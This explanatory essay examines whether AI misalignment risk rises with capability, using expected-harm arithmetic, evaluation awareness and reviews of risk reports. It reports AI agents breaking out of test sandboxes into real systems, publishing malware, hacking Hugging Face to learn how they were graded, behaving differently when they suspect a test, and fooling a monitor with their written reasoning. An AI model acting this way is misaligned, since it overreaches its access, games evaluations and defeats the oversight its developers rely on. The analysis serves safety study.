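Evaluation awareness can make a newer model look safer than an older one even when their tendencies are identical. Suppose both models reach outside the sandbox in 50% of cases when they suspect nothing, and in 1% when they suspect a test. If the older model is suspicious in 20% of cases, its overall rate will be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 40%. If the newer one is suspicious in 96%, its rate will be 0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 1%, or about 3%, which would make it look more than ten times safer.

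The example doesn't show that this happened with Mythos 5.2. A model may consider that it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway. Suspicion could even make behaviour worse if a model decides that nothing around it is real and that breaking out will hurt nobody.

Researchers could compare the cases in which a model writes that it suspects a test with those in which it doesn't. But with a model as suspicious as the newer one in the example, only 40 of every 1,000 cases would be without stated suspicion, and those might be unusual in other ways. A model can also suspect a test without writing so. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, and models' written reasoning is one of the main things monitors read.

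More capable models are probably better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes them look safer than they are. Weak models also look safer than they are, because they lack the skill to carry out harmful actions. Models of intermediate capability may therefore look the worst, since they can carry out these actions but don't recognise the test. A single correlation between capability and misbehaviour would miss this pattern, because a rise followed by an equal fall gives a correlation near zero.

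## Can danger grow with capability when bad tendencies do not?

The harm AI systems do depends on more than how often they misbehave. It also depends on how much people use them and how bad each case is. If people use a system N times, it misbehaves in a share r of those uses, and each case does harm h on average, then

expected harm = N × r × h.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent 1,000 jobs a month, and the agent breaks a rule in 3% of them, or 30 jobs. The next version breaks a rule in only 1% of jobs, so the company trusts it with 10,000 a month, and it breaks a rule in 100 of them. The rate has fallen by two thirds, but the number of violations has more than tripled. The rate would have to fall to 0.3% to keep the number of violations at 30.

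Each case may also do more damage. If the old agent drafted letters and a typical case cost $50 to fix, the harm came to $1,500 a month. If the new agent pays suppliers and a typical case costs $2,000 to fix, the harm is $200,000 a month.

An average can depend mostly on rare cases that a small sample is likely to miss. If 99 cases in 100 cost $10 each and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $10,000, but a company that has seen only 30 cases has probably seen none that cost more than $10.

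So harm can grow while an agent's behaviour improves. But if r is zero, the harm is zero too, however capable the agent is and however much people use it, because there is no bad tendency for capability to amplify.

### Three reasons to expect more risk

Ryan Greenblatt gives three reasons why risk rises with capability in Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*. They affect different parts of the formula:

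| As AI systems become more capable | What grows | Does this contradict independence? |
|---|---|---|
| They are more likely to be seriously misaligned | r, for the worst kinds of behaviour | Yes |
| People use them more and give them more access | N and h | No |
| They are better at gaining power and causing harm | h | No |

Greenblatt uses "serious misalignment" to mean that a system strategically deceives its developers and works against them, and that the developers fail to notice this or train it out. He expects more capable models to do more of their reasoning in a form nobody can read. He also expects more of their ability to come from reward training on long tasks, which he thinks makes misalignment more likely.

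These two expectations contradict independence in different ways. If reward training produces skill and bad goals, they will be correlated, but neither will cause the other, as in the earlier two-workshop example. Unreadable reasoning is closer to a causal link, because the ability itself makes bad goals harder to find and remove. A reader's comment on *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* suggests another causal link. People can oversee a weak system's training fairly well, but they make more mistakes as a system's work gets harder to judge, and training on those mistakes can teach the system the wrong goals.

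Greater access can make AI systems more dangerous even if their goals stay the same. People now check most AI output and limit what agents can do, partly because the agents aren't good enough to justify giving them more freedom. Greenblatt expects companies to let powerful systems run on their own at massive scale because it will be very productive. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly warns policymakers that misalignment could become more dangerous as systems gain autonomy and tools, even if today's models have no malicious objectives.

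Greater ability would matter even if access stayed the same. A more capable system could do subtler damage within its assigned job, for example by slowly weakening the company's computer security. It would also have a better chance of escaping. Greenblatt notes that an escaped system would still have to outcompete humanity to take over the world, which would be hard even if its developer had been completely reckless.

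He guessed that the risk from AI that makes AI research three times faster was about as bad as a 0.25% chance of an AI takeover. His guess rose to 5% for AI that makes research ten times faster and 25% for AI that can just about do all of it without people. These figures assume that the company makes no special effort against hidden misalignment, and he calls them very uncertain.

The guesses cover all three reasons together, but there is a limit to how much access and ability can explain. If only a seriously misaligned system would take over, a takeover can't be more likely than serious misalignment. Someone who puts the chance of serious misalignment at 5% for every level of capability can accept a rise in risk from 0.25% to nearly 5%, but not to 25%. If they put it at 30% throughout, they could accept all three figures without thinking that capability makes goals worse. So even if goals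 and capability are independent, the danger depends on how common bad goals are.

### Low risk because of limited ability

In METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. They gave more weight to the models' limited capabilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

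Limited ability makes it easier to be confident that a model is safe, because the argument holds whatever the model's goals are. If a model has no chance of taking over a data centre, nobody has to find out whether it has that goal. The reviewers could therefore agree with Anthropic's conclusion without being sure about Claude's goals.

But this reason weakens as the relevant abilities improve. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of having a dangerous goal and, if it has one, a 1% chance of being able to achieve it. The risk is 0.02 × 0.01, or 1 in 5,000. If a later model has the same 2% chance of a dangerous goal but a 50% chance of success, the risk is 1 in 100. To bring it back to 1 in 5,000 without better safeguards, the developers would have to reduce the chance of a dangerous goal to 0.04%, and they would need much stronger evidence to show that they had.

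That evidence may not be available in time. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

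The models may also have been closer to an important capability threshold than Anthropic thought. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of the July models causing a catastrophe by speeding up AI research was low. But it found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of that risk. If models do speed up research, their limited ability will keep people safe for less time.

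### Reckless models on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find hidden information on a fictional target. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models worked for about 10 to 34 hours per run. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

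Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. It attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning about the evidence. The models were reckless in that they kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. As an example of biased reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name.

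Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this. When researchers reran parts of the test with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. That looks worse than an honest mistake, though it isn't a wish for power. The model sought accounts and passwords to finish the exercise, which is the kind of behaviour the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

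Anthropic had already seen milder forms of both faults. One Claude model, for instance, had reasoned its way into fixing prices in a simulated business. The consequences were more serious this time because the models had an open connection to real systems and could break into them. A much weaker model with the same faults would probably have failed to break in.

Mythos 5 was unusually reckless as well as capable, so the incidents don't show that tendencies stayed the same while ability grew. In a simulated version of the test, it took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.7 and 33% for the later Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 4.7 was less reckless, but it also caused one of the real incidents, so a model didn't have to be as reckless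 as Mythos 5 to do real damage.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a larger incident at OpenAI, in which hundreds of the company's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading them.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of that attack and made the break-ins easy so that the result would depend on willingness rather than skill. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 trained on tasks that rewarded cheating attacked it in 38% of runs, compared with none for the ordinary version. This is strong evidence that training can greatly change a tendency when the model already has the necessary ability.

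Kapoor and Narayanan think these incidents are primarily about security. They say that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment. Control has the practical advantage that a locked connection limits the damage even when nobody knows how reckless the model is. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that control is unsolved and will need continued investment as agents improve, and they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

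### How greater capability reduces harm

Many accidents happen because a system isn't good enough at its job. A more capable medical assistant will misread fewer scans, and a more capable agent is less likely to misunderstand a request and delete the wrong folder.

*Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same roads. As Waymo's cars drive more miles, they have more crashes, but the total number of crashes falls if the cars replace human drivers. The formula for expected harm includes the harm AI does but not the harm it prevents. To judge whether wider use is good, we have to subtract the harm that would have happened without it.

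Greater reliability makes an agent better at carrying out harmful plans as well as useful ones. Skorburg thinks today's language-model agents are much less reliable than they are capable, and that this gap protects people from an AI takeover for now. Suppose an agent has a 50-step plan to repair a company's accounts, or to empty them, and the plan fails if any step does. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the plan about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the plan about 61% of the time.

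Capable AI can also help people find and correct faults. After the incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with possible signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. People could not realistically have read that many transcripts.

Catching a larger share of cases before they do damage can offset a rise in their number. In the example at the start, suppose the company used to catch half of its 30 monthly cases in time, so 15 did harm. If better monitoring catches 95 of the 100 new cases, only 5 do harm. But those 5 would cost $10,000 at $2,000 each, compared with $750 for the earlier 15 at $50 each.

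Monitoring can also fail. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the worst incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the systems weren't real. It flagged about half when researchers hid that reasoning. Greenblatt describes a similar problem from his own experience in Redwood Research's essay on current models. He writes that AI seems to be getting better at making its work look good faster than at making it good, especially when the work is hard to check. Greater capability helps reviewers only if their judgement improves more than the excuses they have to judge.

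### What would decide the balance

Total harm falls if the rate of cases that get past the checks drops faster than use and severity together grow. In the opening example, use grew tenfold and the harm from each case grew fortyfold. Without better monitoring, the rate of rule-breaking would have to fall by a factor of 400, from 3% to 0.0075%, to keep total harm the same.

The company could instead have kept the new agent on letters until it had good evidence of how the agent behaves with money. Waymo did something similar by starting with safety drivers in a limited area of suburban Phoenix. People usually decide how much access a system has, so greater capability doesn't automatically raise N and h. But *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* warns against waiting for AI to solve alignment, because companies will keep giving AI more important work in the meantime.

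It also matters whether people can recover from the first serious failures. Kapoor and Narayanan find it encouraging that rogue behaviour became widely known while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. People can learn from small incidents if damage grows gradually, but not if an early failure permanently removes their control.

Even a very low rate of bad behaviour may not be safe. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) thinks there is a good chance that even early superintelligent systems will do roughly what people intend on the vast majority of inputs. RohanS still tentatively puts the existential risk from misalignment above 10% in that case, because of what the systems might do on the rest. Owen Cotton-Barratt replies that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large-scale unintended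 goals, though rare lapses make it more likely that people end up with such systems.

Their disagreement depends on how much an agent can do during one lapse. An agent that misbehaves in one job and returns to normal in the next has only that job in which to do lasting damage, and other systems may notice. It could do much more if the job were training its successor, because it might permanently instill in the successor a goal that it rarely acts on itself.
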